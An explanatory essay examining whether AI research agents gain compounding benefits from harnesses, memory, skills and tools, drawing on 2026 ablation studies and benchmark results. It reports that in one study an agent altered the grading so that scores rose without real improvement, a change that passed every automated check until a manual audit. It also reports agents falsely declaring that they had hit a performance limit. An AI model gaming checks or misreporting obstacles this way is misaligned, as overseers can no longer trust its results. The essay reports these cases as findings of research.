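# Whether AI research automation compounds through memory, tools and agent harnesses

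## What is a harness, and what is claimed for it?

AI research automation means using AI systems to propose research ideas, write the code that tests them, run the experiments and judge the results. It is easiest in AI research, where an experiment is a computer program and another program can score the outcome.

Every such system is built around a *model*, a trained neural network whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed while it is in use. A language model takes in text and continues it. It cannot open a file, run a program or look up what it tried yesterday on its own. Ordinary software around the model provides these abilities, and engineers call this software a *harness*, or sometimes scaffolding. The model and harness together make up an *agent*.

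Many people hope, and some worry, that a harness can turn a capable model into an automated researcher. Each project would leave the harness better equipped for the next, so scientific output could rise faster and faster. Some of these claims are much easier to show than others, and evidence for those does not settle the rest.

Writers do not yet agree on what counts as part of a harness. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) uses the equation "Agent = Model + Harness" and counts everything except the model as harness, including the rules for routing subtasks to different models. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines the harness by its function, which is to determine what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the system keeps its state, when checks run and when work stops. In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), all the parts serve to give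 the model "everything useful and nothing irrelevant or misleading" at every step. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the field, offers its own account only as a synthesis of patterns in current systems, because the concept is not yet settled.

How broadly "harness" is defined affects which gains are credited to it. Under the broadest definition, switching to a stronger model for half the subtasks would count as a harness improvement. Testing what the surrounding software contributes requires a narrower definition, in which the harness is the software that supplies a model with context, memory, tools, checks and a control loop while the model stays the same.

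### One turn of the research cycle

In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built a *research agent*, which proposes, runs and evaluates experiments over many steps. Its loop is simple enough to follow by hand. One of its tasks is an old contest from Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site, to detect right whale calls in audio clips. The agent has 22,692 clips to train on, and the grader tests it on another 25,149. A random ranking of the clips scores 0.5, a perfect one scores 1, and a gold medal required 0.98961. The agent starts from a deliberately weak solution and has 100 attempts to improve it.

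Each attempt opens with a choice of move. The agent can propose a new approach, refine its current solution or debug a failure in it. Next it picks from its *skills*. A skill is a stored, reusable lesson or procedure, in words or code, that the agent can retrieve for a new attempt; for the whale clips one might record, say, that turning the sound into an image of frequency over time helped. The harness then assembles everything the model will read:

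$$C_t = [T, R_t, K_t, \Phi(H_t)], \qquad |C_t| \le 32{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

Here $T$ is the task description, $R_t$ a set of standing rules, $K_t$ the skills just picked, and $H_t$ the history of all attempts before attempt $t$. The limit of 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) is the agent's *context window*, the amount of text it can take into account at once. The history soon outgrows this window, so a rule, $\Phi$, cuts it down. In the simplest version of the agent, $\Phi$ drops the oldest attempts first, and the model sees on average only the last 6.2 attempts in full. With so short a history, the model can repeat at attempt 60 something that failed at attempt 6.

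The model now writes a program, which something else has to run. Most agents do this through *tools*, functions outside the model that it can call by writing a request. *SkVM* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which the model reasons about what to do and requests a file or a command, the harness passes the request on and returns the result, and the model reasons again until the task is done. Tam and colleagues' harness runs every program automatically. It trains on the whale clips, grades the predictions, and returns the score with the program's printed output. On a scale where a do-nothing entry (0.5) gets 0 and a gold medal (0.98961) gets 100, a score of 0.90 becomes 100 × (0.90 − 0.5) / (0.98961 − 0.5), or about 82.

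Last, the agent writes down what it learned, as one new skill, several or none, and the next attempt begins.

The model's weights do not change across the 100 attempts. Anything the agent has learned is stored in its *memory*, the records outside the weights that the harness later loads back into the context window. If those files are deleted, the agent loses what it learned. Tam and colleagues start every task with an empty skill library, so no skills learned in the whale contest carry over to the next one.

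Other harnesses for this loop are much smaller or much larger. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released a minimal one. *karpathy/autoresearch*, a guide to the program, describes an agent that edits a training script, trains a small language model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the score improved or reverts it otherwise. The agent runs about 100 experiments a night.

*Auto-RecSys* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta for research on recommendation models, where a single training run can take days. The harness tests several ideas at once on different servers and keeps their state in a shared store, so that if one session fails, another can continue the experiment. Plain-language skill files guide the language model's planning and diagnosis. For operations that must be exact, such as updating an experiment's status, the language model calls fixed scripts as tools,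 because one wrong field in a status file can corrupt the whole experiment. The agent also keeps a playbook for each recommendation model, with working commands, hardware settings and known dead ends, which are written as "DO NOT" instructions.

### The argument in steps

The case for expecting a great deal from such systems runs as follows.

1. Models have abilities that they cannot use unaided.
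2. A suitable harness releases those abilities.
3. The agent's work leaves behind memory, skills and tools.
4. These improve later work, including work on the harness itself.
5. So research output accelerates.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) supports the first step in this chain, stating that scaffolding draws out a model's latent capabilities, which "do not emerge by default". The essay, based on interviews with ten of the company's own researchers and engineers, also gives a reason to expect the stock of skills to matter. Models have the knowledge in papers and textbooks but lack the craft a scientist uses to get a cell line to grow, and a skill file can carry some of that craft from one user to another. However, the essay reports that early scaffolds often failed to transfer to other agents, or even to the next generation of the models they depended on, so part of the stock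 can lose its value when the model changes.

*AReaL-RSI* (2026) is a clear example of turning finished research into material that later agents can reuse. It defines a researcher's harness as $h = (p, \mathcal{K}, \mathcal{S})$, where $p$ is an orientation that guides which hypotheses to pursue, $\mathcal{K}$ is knowledge of what worked and under which conditions it failed, and $\mathcal{S}$ is a set of skills with their steps and checks. After a research campaign, the system revises all three based on the evidence and publishes them for later teams of agents. The model's weights, its tool permissions and the way the system organises the work do not change.

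Several groups have also used agents to work on the harness itself. In *Meta-Harness* (2026), a coding agent writes new harness code and the system tests it. The agent can then search the full code and logs of every earlier attempt. *SoL-Pi* (2026) reports four mechanisms, found by automated search, that reduce repeated work. One targets cases where an agent edits a file and then issues a separate command to test it.

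Li and colleagues saw something similar during ordinary research. The agent's background monitors kept failing after three to five hours, because each check added text to the context window until it overflowed. The agent worked out the cause, designed a replacement that starts each check with a fresh prompt, and submitted the code change.

So steps 3 and 4 do happen, but step 5 requires more. A repaired monitor makes later experiments less likely to stall, but it may not make the next repair come any sooner.

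### Good's machine and Drexler's tools

The argument that AI research would accelerate itself is much older than language models. The statistician I. J. Good made it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), and the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge quotes the central passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

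Good's argument concerns a single machine and applies only once that machine is better than people at everything. Eric Drexler drops both conditions in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He describes improvement as "systemic, not internal to distinct systems or agents". It happens in the research process, across many tools and services, and no system has to rewrite itself. He argues that if advances in AI let people gradually automate and speed up every human task, this will include the parts of AI research that are not yet automated, since those are human tasks. Advances in AI would then speed up all of AI research, including the research that produces them. Drexler had earlier told an audience at EA Global (2018), an effective altruism conference, that in practice developers use each new technique in their ongoing work as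 soon as they have it.

In a later essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, he gives an example from before AI agents. People who trained neural networks once had to derive the gradients, the formulas for adjusting each weight, by hand for each family of models. Software such as Theano then automated this, which opened specialist work to far more researchers. The field moved faster, partly towards building more such software, although no machine had improved itself.

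A harness with its memory, skills and tools fits Drexler's picture far better than Good's, since the model at its core stays the same. But Drexler's syllogism implies only that there is a speedup, which could be large or could come as a series of speedups each smaller than the last. He acknowledges this when he writes that relaxing one bottleneck brings only incremental change, while breaking all of them would mean a revolution. In 2019 he also expected that making fundamental innovations and defining what an automated search should look through would depend on human insight for some time.

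### Enabling, accumulation and compounding

The five steps contain three separate claims. *Enabling* is the claim that a model can do a piece of research only with a suitable harness. *Accumulation* is the claim that a growing stock of memory, skills or tools improves later work or reduces the resources it needs. *Compounding* is the claim that a gain makes further gains arrive faster.

Three imaginary laboratories each produce 10 validated results a month. Laboratory A installs a harness that doubles its speed once. In Laboratory B, the agents leave enough useful records to raise monthly output by 2 results each month. In Laboratory C, each month's tools make it faster to build the next month's, so output grows by 5 per cent in the first month, 6 per cent in the second, 7 per cent in the third and so on.

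| Month | A: one doubling | B: steady addition | C: rising growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 20 | 22 | 15 |
| 12 | 20 | 34 | 33 |
| 24 | 20 | 58 | 374 |

At six months C looks like the worst investment of the three, and at twelve its output is almost the same as B's. Anyone who looked only at the level of output would learn very little in the first year about which kind of laboratory they had. The monthly growth rates give it away: B's falls from 20 per cent in the first month to about 6 per cent in the twelfth, while C's climbs from 5 to 16. (A constant growth rate, like interest on savings, is the mild form of compounding. The additions get bigger although the percentage does not.)

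The simplest way to test whether a harness enables research is to run the same model on the same task with the same budget, once with the harness and once without it. Researchers call an experiment that removes or changes a single part an *ablation*. Tam and colleagues ran one on skills, and agents with a plain skill library did 2.1 per cent better on average than agents with none. The skills helped, but they fell well short of enabling the research, because the agents without them still did it. *Meta-Harness* cites a far larger effect from earlier work, a sixfold gap on one benchmark when only the harness around a fixed model changed. That result does not show whether the weaker set-up could have matched the stronger one with more attempts.

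To test whether an agent benefits from accumulated records, it has to be compared on new work with the same agent after its records are wiped. The number of records is weak evidence of a benefit. With one of Tam and colleagues' three models, the plain library held 312 skills at the end of a run on the Kaggle tasks, but most of the benefit of a large library depends on the agent finding the right entry.

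Li and colleagues come closer to providing the evidence the claim needs. Over 31 experiments on one recommendation model, they counted the steps their agent spent recovering from operational failures, such as a wrong hardware setting or a job that had to run again. The count fell from 4.0 per experiment at the start to 1.3 as the playbook filled up. Then the team switched to a new baseline model, and five experiments in a row needed repairs. In the next six, the count was 0.5 per experiment. The team did no parallel run without a playbook, so other causes could have helped, but the return of failures after the switch is what one would expect if the lessons were real and tied to a particular set-up. The system saved researchers' attention, though the training runs still took days.

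Compounding is the hardest of the three to establish because it requires evidence from a series of improvements, in which each one brings the next sooner or makes it larger. Outside inputs, especially human labour and training compute, must also be held constant, because a laboratory that doubles its staff will speed up too. Progress that keeps speeding up under those conditions is *self-sustaining acceleration*. A growth rate can rise for a while and then flatten if each improvement is harder to find than the last. The long-run result depends on whether this growing difficulty outweighs the boost that each improvement gives to the next.

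## How much of an AI system's research ability comes from the harness?

Testing the enabling claim means changing the harness while keeping the model fixed, but many evaluation tools do the opposite. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) notes that some keep a minimal harness fixed so that researchers can compare models. Systems built specially for research have fixed experiment cycles, search trees or specialised agent roles. According to *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026), this makes it hard to separate what the harness contributed from what the agent could do anyway.

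### Why checks matter on long tasks

There is a simple reason to expect the harness to matter. Suppose a research task takes 100 steps, the agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance that every step goes right is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

Now add a harness that tests each step, catches nine mistakes in ten and has the agent put them right. The error rate per step falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000:

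$$(1 - 0.01 \times 0.1)^{100} = 0.999^{100} \approx 0.90$$

The model is exactly as good as before, yet the system now finishes the task 90 per cent of the time instead of 37.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, so a mistake at one step doesn't make a mistake at the next more likely, and that the check catches every kind of mistake equally well. Neither is true of real research. An agent that misreads its goal will get many steps wrong in a row, while other runs will have no errors. If errors cluster like this, 37 per cent is too pessimistic for the agent without checks, because the same number of errors spoils fewer runs.

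The 90 per cent is probably too optimistic, because the mistakes a check misses tend to be alike. If the agent misunderstands the goal in one run out of five, and the check rests on the same misunderstanding, the success rate cannot exceed 80 per cent, however many steps the harness checks.

In *The Agentic Scientist*, Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) had agents improve a program that trains a language model to solve mathematics problems. In two of its three runs, one agent also changed the grading so that the trained model could give several answers and submit the most common one. This inflated the scores without improving the training. The instructions didn't say that the grading had to stay the same, so the harness's checklist didn't cover it, and the programs passed every automated check. The researchers found the change only when they audited the programs by hand.

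Checks work best when someone can say in advance what a correct result looks like. *Research with AI Agents* (Lotz and Wenzel, 2026) concludes that agents are also most efficient under that condition. Much of research doesn't meet it, so the gain from 37 to 90 is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

### The same model in two harnesses

The most striking comparison of harnesses using the same model comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made of unfamiliar games. The games come without instructions, so an agent has to explore them, infer the rules and the goal, and plan its moves (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, published two scores for it on the same day. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness, at a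 cost of $26,000, and 99.9 per cent in a harness called the Provider Adapter, at a cost of $19,000 (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

The two harnesses differ mainly in how they handle earlier turns. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. *When the harness decides success* (2026) describes a close copy that returns only the visible text of earlier turns, without the reasoning behind them, and drops the oldest turns once the history passes 175,000 characters. The model can see that it moved left ten turns ago, but it has to work out again why. The Provider Adapter returns the model's hidden reasoning and condenses a long conversation, whereas the Standard harness cuts it off. So a good part of the 37-point gap may be ability that the model has but can't use in the Standard harness, which fits the definition of a harness as context management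 in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*.

It isn't clear which of these differences matters most. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7 per cent in the Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none". Preserved reasoning is therefore probably not the whole explanation, since there should be little to preserve with reasoning turned off. To separate the causes, *When the harness decides success* tests one Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, in four configurations between the Standard harness and the Adapter. It uses four games that all had published gaps of at least 20 points, which makes a cause easier to find but means the results are a poor guide to the size of a typical gap.

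OpenAI had reported the same effect about five weeks earlier with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two settings in its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) keep the model's reasoning and condense long conversations. With both on, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

That game is about as close as this evidence comes to showing enabling in the strict sense. Across the whole benchmark, Astra did well in the worse harness and nearly perfectly in the better one, so the better harness greatly improved its performance at something it could already do. The games are also very different from research, where nobody has designed the problems to have solutions.

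### Taking a research harness apart

Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Building Agent Harnesses for Scientific Curation from Multimodal Sources*, tested a harness called Beaver on collecting data from published drug trials. Drug researchers need the results in one consistent table, but the numbers are scattered through the text, tables and plots of each paper. Beaver splits the extraction into four stages, from easy facts about the study to hard ones about outcomes. It has tools for reading tables and measuring points on a plot, and it records where each value came from. It also improves itself over 34 rounds, in each of which an agent examines the failures, changes the harness, and keeps the change if the score goes up.

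On 23 papers about Alzheimer's disease, Beaver scored 81.0 out of 100 for agreement with records made by experts. The ordinary coding agent inside it scored 57.4 on its own, running the same model (GPT-5.4). For one paper, the strongest rival agent extracted 15 rows, which covered only the patients' final visit, while Beaver read the plots and extracted all 80.

Zhang and Liu then removed one part at a time:

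| Version | Score | Tokens used over the 34 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Full Beaver | 81.0 | 743 million |
| Without records of where values came from | 70.7 | 722 million |
| Without tools for tables and plots | 66.1 | 555 million |
| Without task structure | 60.5 | 700 million |

The version without task structure, in the last row, used the same model, the same number of rounds and 94 per cent as many tokens as the full system. It scored 3.1 points above the plain agent, while full Beaver scored 23.6 points above it. The small difference in compute clearly doesn't explain that gap. Without stages, the agent couldn't tell where a failure arose, so most of its rounds of revision didn't help.

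However, Beaver tuned itself on 8 of the 23 papers in the final test, so some of its lead over the plain agent may come from fitting those papers. This affects the comparison between versions of Beaver much less, because they all had the same advantage.

A more elaborate harness can also do worse. Meta-Harness, the general system for rewriting harness code, scored 48.0 on these papers with the same model, below the plain agent.

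The same thing happens in research on training data. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent had to choose 10,000 training examples from a pool of 665,000 for a model that answers questions about images. It had ten attempts, each followed by a fixed training run and a test. Training on randomly chosen examples gave an average test score of 31.9, and training on the whole pool gave 37.1.

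The agent was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model Claude Opus 4.7. With only the task and the commands it averaged 33.7 over three sessions, but it did so by fiddling. Once it had found a workable mix of sources, it mostly adjusted the proportions. The researchers tried four kinds of extra guidance:

| Guidance | What the agent had to do | Mean score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
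| None | Run the loop | 33.7 | 34.0 |
| Light: list of strategies | Nothing; the list was optional | 33.8 | 34.0 |
| Light: summaries of papers | Nothing; the summaries were optional | 33.6 | 33.7 |
| Heavy: self-research | Justify every change with evidence from earlier runs | 32.9 | 33.3 |
| Heavy: adapt papers | Turn a published method into code on every attempt | 34.0 | 34.9 |

The light harnesses changed what the agent wrote in its plans more than what it did. The self-research rules raised the share of its attempts that rested on concrete evidence from 57 to 91 per cent, but its scores went down. Only the rule about adapting papers led to something new. After several failures, the agent combined a known method for picking difficult examples with a filter to remove those that were probably noise. The resulting 10,000 examples beat the best sets of 100,000 that the published methods had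 chosen.

That result came from a single session. On average, the paper-adapting harness scored only 0.3 points higher than no guidance, and its worst session scored 32.6. It is therefore worth using mainly for a laboratory that can run many sessions and keep the best. Kang and colleagues caution that each heavy harness combines several changes, so the experiment can't show which one helped.

Sakana AI's Agentic Scientist covers a whole research project, from hypothesis to written paper. An ideation agent writes a testable hypothesis, a plan and a checklist, but is not allowed to run experiments. An execution agent carries out the plan and gathers evidence for each item on the checklist. Several workers do this in parallel and share a memory of their results and failures. Afterwards, the harness runs baselines and ablations on the best program, drafts a paper with a source for every claim,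 and has a separate agent check the draft for exaggeration.

On the mathematics-training task, the best program raised accuracy on unseen problems from 47.8 to 68.0 per cent. Lange and colleagues then removed the shared memory between two workers and ran each version three times. Without shared memory, the search was slower and the weaker worker fell further behind, but the best programs' final scores were about the same, with no statistically significant difference. Adding a second worker also sped up the search. Two workers matched one worker's best score in less than half the time, and four brought no further improvement.

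On this task, then, shared memory and parallel workers made the work faster. (Tam and colleagues' controlled study of memory mechanisms, across three models, is a more direct test of what memory adds.) The paper's abstract also credits the orchestration layer, which coordinates the agents and checks their work, with making the research reliable. That may be true, but the main text has no comparison with and without that layer.

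### The same harness with different models

Newer models can also improve results when the harness stays the same. The Agentic Scientist's predecessor, The AI Scientist, generated ideas, ran experiments, wrote a manuscript and reviewed it automatically. According to the Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026), an AI-drafted and human-edited summary, the system's developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a major machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold and two fell short. The team withdrew the successful paper, as it had agreed to do beforehand. When the team put newer models into the same system, an automated reviewer rated the papers clearly better. The reviewer predicted real acceptance decisions with 69 per cent balanced accuracy, so it could detect a broad trend but was unreliable on any one paper.

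Lange and colleagues tested 14 pairings of models and coding harnesses on five research tasks, for a total of 70 campaigns, and had an automated reviewer score the papers. Switching between Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source harnesses Pi and OpenCode made little difference when the model stayed the same. The choice of model mattered more. No harness was consistently best, and OpenCode came last with GPT-5.6 Sol but first with Claude Opus 5. However, all 70 campaigns ran inside The Agentic Scientist, which may have reduced the differences between the coding harnesses by giving them all the same plans, memory and checks.

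Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Act As a Real Researcher*, have no such outer layer. Their benchmark contains 82 small tasks from the working life of a research intern, such as reviewing a manuscript, setting up an experiment or recognising a dead end. They tested 16 pairings, and three of the models ran in all three harnesses. The figures are percentages of tasks completed:

| Model | Claude Code | Hermes Agent | mini-SWE-agent |
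|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62.2 | 64.6 | 68.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 56.3 | 61.4 | 59.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.1 | 58.1 | 56.8 |

Changing the harness (reading across a row) moves the score by 2 to 6 points, while changing the model (reading down a column) moves it by 6 to 12, so the model matters roughly twice as much on these tasks. Both effects are small in absolute terms. The difference between 62.2 and 68.3 per cent, for example, is five tasks out of 82.

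On ARC-AGI-3, the model matters even more than Astra's two scores suggest. In the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Astra scored 62.7, so changing the model alone added 55 points. The better harness added another 37, raising Astra's score to 99.9. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes only the 99.9. Many reports compared that figure with Sol's 7.8, which credits the new model with the harness's contribution as well. TNW later acknowledged that it had made this comparison.

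Beaver's papers are the exception. In Claude Code, moving from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 raised the score from 58.0 to 58.5, less than the variation between runs. Beaver added more than 20 points with a fixed model. The small model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 44.0, so the model did matter up to a point. Beyond that point, the agents were held up by problems the harness could fix, such as reading exact values off a plot.

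The model and the harness interact, so no single percentage of research ability comes from the harness. In the table above, replacing MiniMax-M2.7 with Claude Opus 4.7 adds 11.5 points in mini-SWE-agent but 6.1 in Claude Code, so the model's contribution depends on the harness. To measure this properly, researchers have to test every model in every harness, as *Pairing Matters* (2026) does for coding agents.

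### Do better models make the harness unnecessary?

If the model usually matters more, harnesses may be useful only temporarily. A harness that breaks a job into stages, for example, makes up for a model that plans badly. On this view, once models can plan well on their own, the stages just get in the way.

Wang and colleagues interpret their results this way. Their strongest model did best in mini-SWE-agent, the most minimal of the three harnesses, and they suggest that rigid harnesses restrict highly capable models. The history of The AI Scientist also fits, since its first version needed code templates written by people and its second could start from a broad research direction. Kang and colleagues' experiment fits too, because a strong model got worse results with a self-research harness that imposed good scientific habits. Google DeepMind reports that early scaffolds often failed to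 carry over to the next generation of models, as one would expect if this is happening.

However, the evidence from Wang and colleagues is weaker than it looks. Agents finished almost all of their tasks in under ten minutes, so a memory or a system of checks had little opportunity to help. Stronger models also did not clearly benefit more from the minimal harness. Of the three models in the table, only Claude Opus 4.7 did best in it, while the other two did best in Hermes Agent, which has far more built in. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.6, which Wang and colleagues ran in only two harnesses each, also did better in the minimal one. One of the hardest tasks favoured Claude Code instead. It included a manuscript with fabricated data, recognisable because the last digits were all identical, and only Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code noticed.

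The reply to the absorption view is that people don't keep giving better models the same tasks. The step calculation makes this concrete. Imagine a new model that gets 99.9 per cent of steps right unaided. It completes the 100-step task 90 per cent of the time, so it has absorbed everything the old harness contributed. But its owners will now want to try tasks of 1,000 steps, and

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

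which is exactly where the old model started. Checks that catch nine errors in ten would again raise the figure to 90 per cent. On this argument the harness is never finished, because the longest task worth attempting always lies just beyond what the model can do alone.

Sakana's own systems developed in this way. The Agentic Scientist no longer uses templates, but it has parallel workers, checklists and audits that the first version lacked. People also did much of the checking. Researchers submitted one paper from the system to a conference, which accepted it as a talk. For that paper, they chose the direction, verified every reference, and changed a claim that one method "significantly exceeds" another to say that the two perform on par.

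Astra, the strongest model tested, gained 37 points from a better harness, which also supports the reply. However, the Adapter gives the model less guidance than the Standard harness does, because it leaves out the instruction to take notes. It adds access to the model's own earlier work.

I think this points to a distinction that the two sides tend to miss.

The absorption view is plausible for the parts of a harness that contain advice, such as how to divide up a task or when to write things down, because a better model can learn to do without it. The view is much less plausible for the parts that provide what a model with fixed weights can't supply for itself, such as results from earlier runs, a machine to run the experiment on, or a test that the model didn't write.

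Beaver is hard to classify under this distinction. Its most valuable part was the task structure, which is mostly advice, and it added about 20 points to the score of GPT-5.4, a strong model. But GPT-5.4 is older than Astra, and a newer model might divide up the work just as well unprompted. Repeating the ablation with each new generation of models would settle the matter. If the gain on these papers shrinks, models are learning to provide the structure themselves, and if a similar gain then appears on longer jobs, the reply is also right.

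Parts of a harness go out of date, and somebody has to keep rebuilding them. Models can do some of this rebuilding, but in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) their revisions brought uneven gains on games they had not practised on.

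## Does a research agent improve the longer it works on one problem?

Someone who spends a week on a problem usually works on it better by the end than at the start. An agent with a memory might also improve, since the record of each attempt could make the next one more likely to succeed. This would be accumulation on the smallest scale, with one agent working on one task.

A rising score is poor evidence that an agent improves the longer it works on a problem. The harness keeps the best solution so far, so the score never goes down, and even an agent that tried things at random would sometimes raise it. The better measure is how much each further attempt adds to the score.

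### When the record outgrows the window

The simplest version of Tam and colleagues' agent drops its oldest attempts first. Its average prompt is 18,400 tokens long and includes 6.2 past attempts, so one attempt, with its code, output and reasoning, takes up to 3,000 tokens. A hundred attempts would take up to 300,000 tokens, over nine times the size of the 32,000-token window. The skill library sits outside the window and can grow without limit, but the more lessons it contains, the harder it is to pick the right one.

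Tam and colleagues tested five ways of dealing with this, changing one part of the agent at a time. They ran every version with three OpenAI models on ten Kaggle contests from the MLE-Bench benchmark, with 100 attempts per contest, and on 50 tasks from KernelBench, with 50 attempts per task. In each KernelBench task, the agent is given a calculation for a graphics processor and has to write a program that does it faster. The KernelBench score is the average speedup over PyTorch, a standard software library.

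Two of the five mechanisms manage the history of attempts. *Folding* shrinks every attempt to a digest of two to four sentences. Before each new attempt, the model reads the digests and chooses which attempts to open in full:

$$\Phi(H_t) = [\,d_0, d_1, \dots, d_{t-1},\ \text{full records of the attempts in } U_t\,]$$

Here $d_i$ is the digest of attempt $i$, and $U_t$ is the set of attempts the model selects to reread. The harness adds the full records in order of priority until the space for history runs out.

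*Compaction* keeps one running summary, $m$, and the latest attempts in full. When the context window fills, a model rewrites the summary to cover the older history, $h$, so that $m \leftarrow S(m, h)$. The summary has a limited length, so each experiment gets less room as the run goes on, and the agent can't recover the original record.

The other three manage the skill library. *Deletion* removes any skill the agent hasn't picked for five attempts in a row. *Merging* measures how similar in meaning a new skill is to the existing ones. If its similarity to the closest one is at least 0.8, where 1 means identical, a model rewrites the two as one. *Promotion* turns a skill that contributed to at least one improvement into a standing rule, which appears in every prompt whether or not it is relevant.

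The first row of the table gives the scores of the simplest version, and the others give the percentage change from it:

| | Kaggle, gpt-oss-120b | Kaggle, GPT-6 Luna | Kaggle, GPT-6 Sol | Kernels, gpt-oss-120b | Kernels, GPT-6 Luna | Kernels, GPT-6 Sol | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest version | 70.5 | 86.1 | 93.2 | 1.17× | 1.46× | 2.16× | |
| Folding | +7.9 | +4.2 | +1.6 | +10.3 | +19.2 | +8.3 | +8.6 |
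| Deletion | +4.7 | +1.7 | +1.0 | +6.8 | +5.5 | +4.6 | +4.1 |
| Promotion | +4.4 | +1.0 | +1.2 | +6.0 | +1.4 | +3.7 | +3.0 |
| Merging | +4.5 | +1.2 | +0.9 | +4.3 | +0.7 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Compaction | +1.6 | +0.3 | −1.7 | −0.9 | +0.7 | +1.9 | +0.3 |

The results have no error bars, so a difference of one or two per cent may be noise. Folding's lead is easier to believe because it came first in all six settings.

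Compaction did barely better than discarding old attempts, although it used as many tokens as folding, about 12,100 per prompt. Folding used those tokens to keep separate records of 42 past attempts on average. In the first tenth of a run, when there is little history to manage, about 35 per cent of attempts set a new best with every method. After that, the rate was 12.0 per cent with folding, 10.2 per cent with the simplest version and 9.7 per cent with compaction.

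Merging skills loses detail, as compaction does. In a contest to clean up images of dirty documents, one skill recorded that a particular line of code needed another closing bracket. After three merges, only general advice about balancing brackets was left. At attempt 79, the agent left out the same bracket again. At attempt 80, it retrieved the merged skill but did not fix the faulty line, and it failed with the same error.

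Promoted lessons can stay in the prompt after they go out of date. In another contest, the agent promoted a rule at attempt 15 about tuning a decision-tree method. At attempt 30 it switched to a neural network, which produced every later improvement, but the rule about trees stayed in the prompt.

Tam and colleagues then combined folding and deletion in a harness called MLEvolver. They ran it with GPT-6 Sol against two existing research harnesses: AIDE, which searches a tree of candidate programs, and OpenEvolve, which produces new programs from a population of old ones. MLEvolver won medals in 16 of 22 Kaggle contests, while AIDE won 13 and OpenEvolve 14. The gap was much wider on 50 KernelBench tasks that involve whole neural networks. MLEvolver's programs ran more than twice as fast as PyTorch on 31 of them, over double AIDE's count and over four times OpenEvolve's.

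The size of the context window still mattered, even with good memory management. With GPT-6 Luna, MLEvolver reached that double speed on 5 tasks, and on 10 when its window was four times as large.

### Do stronger models need the record less?

Stronger models made less use of the skill library. The weakest of the three, gpt-oss-120b, retrieved 6.4 to 7.1 skills per attempt, GPT-6 Luna retrieved 1.2 to 1.9, and GPT-6 Sol, the strongest, retrieved 0.5 to 0.6. The models also retrieved different kinds of skills. Just over half of those that gpt-oss-120b retrieved suggested something new to try, while three quarters of those that Sol retrieved were about protecting what already worked.

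Folding does not clearly become less useful as models get stronger. On the Kaggle contests, it improved scores by 7.9 per cent for gpt-oss-120b, the weakest model, 4.2 per cent for Luna and 1.6 per cent for Sol, the strongest. But Sol had little left to gain, because it scored 93.2 without folding on a scale where 100 is a gold medal and only beating the gold-medal threshold earns more. Folding closed 19 per cent of the remaining gap to gold for gpt-oss-120b, 26 per cent for Luna and 22 per cent for Sol. KernelBench left more room for improvement, and its gains of 10.3, 19.2 and 8.3 per cent show no steady fall either.

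As models get stronger, stored skills may lose their value sooner than records of earlier attempts. Skills are mostly advice, whereas a model can't supply the results of earlier attempts for itself. The strongest model retrieved few skills, but access to earlier results stayed useful. Three models are too few to establish a trend, though, and a model that retrieves one skill may simply be choosing better than one that retrieves seven. Deletion still gave Sol a 4.6 per cent gain on KernelBench.

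### When the record holds the agent back

Folding works by showing the agent more of its past. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, report agents that did better after losing nearly all of theirs. (The similar names are a coincidence. Tan's group is mainly at Berkeley, and Tam's is mainly in Hong Kong.)

Tam's harness builds a fresh prompt for every attempt, whereas Tan's agents normally work in one continuous *session*. Each attempt in a session is another turn in the same conversation, so the model sees its earlier reasoning as well as its earlier results.

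One of Tan and colleagues' four tasks is a take-home programming test that Anthropic published. It asks for a program that runs in as few clock cycles as possible on a simulated processor. The reference program takes 147,734 cycles. Three agents worked on the task separately with $40 each. Of the 763 turns they completed, 532 produced no new program, and these used two thirds of the money. In all but one of those turns, the agent read at most one file, announced that it had reached a plateau, and stopped. When its program took 1,710 cycles, one agent wrote that it had reached "the practical limit of this machine configuration". It later reduced this to 1,644, and a team of agents in the same study reached 1,077.

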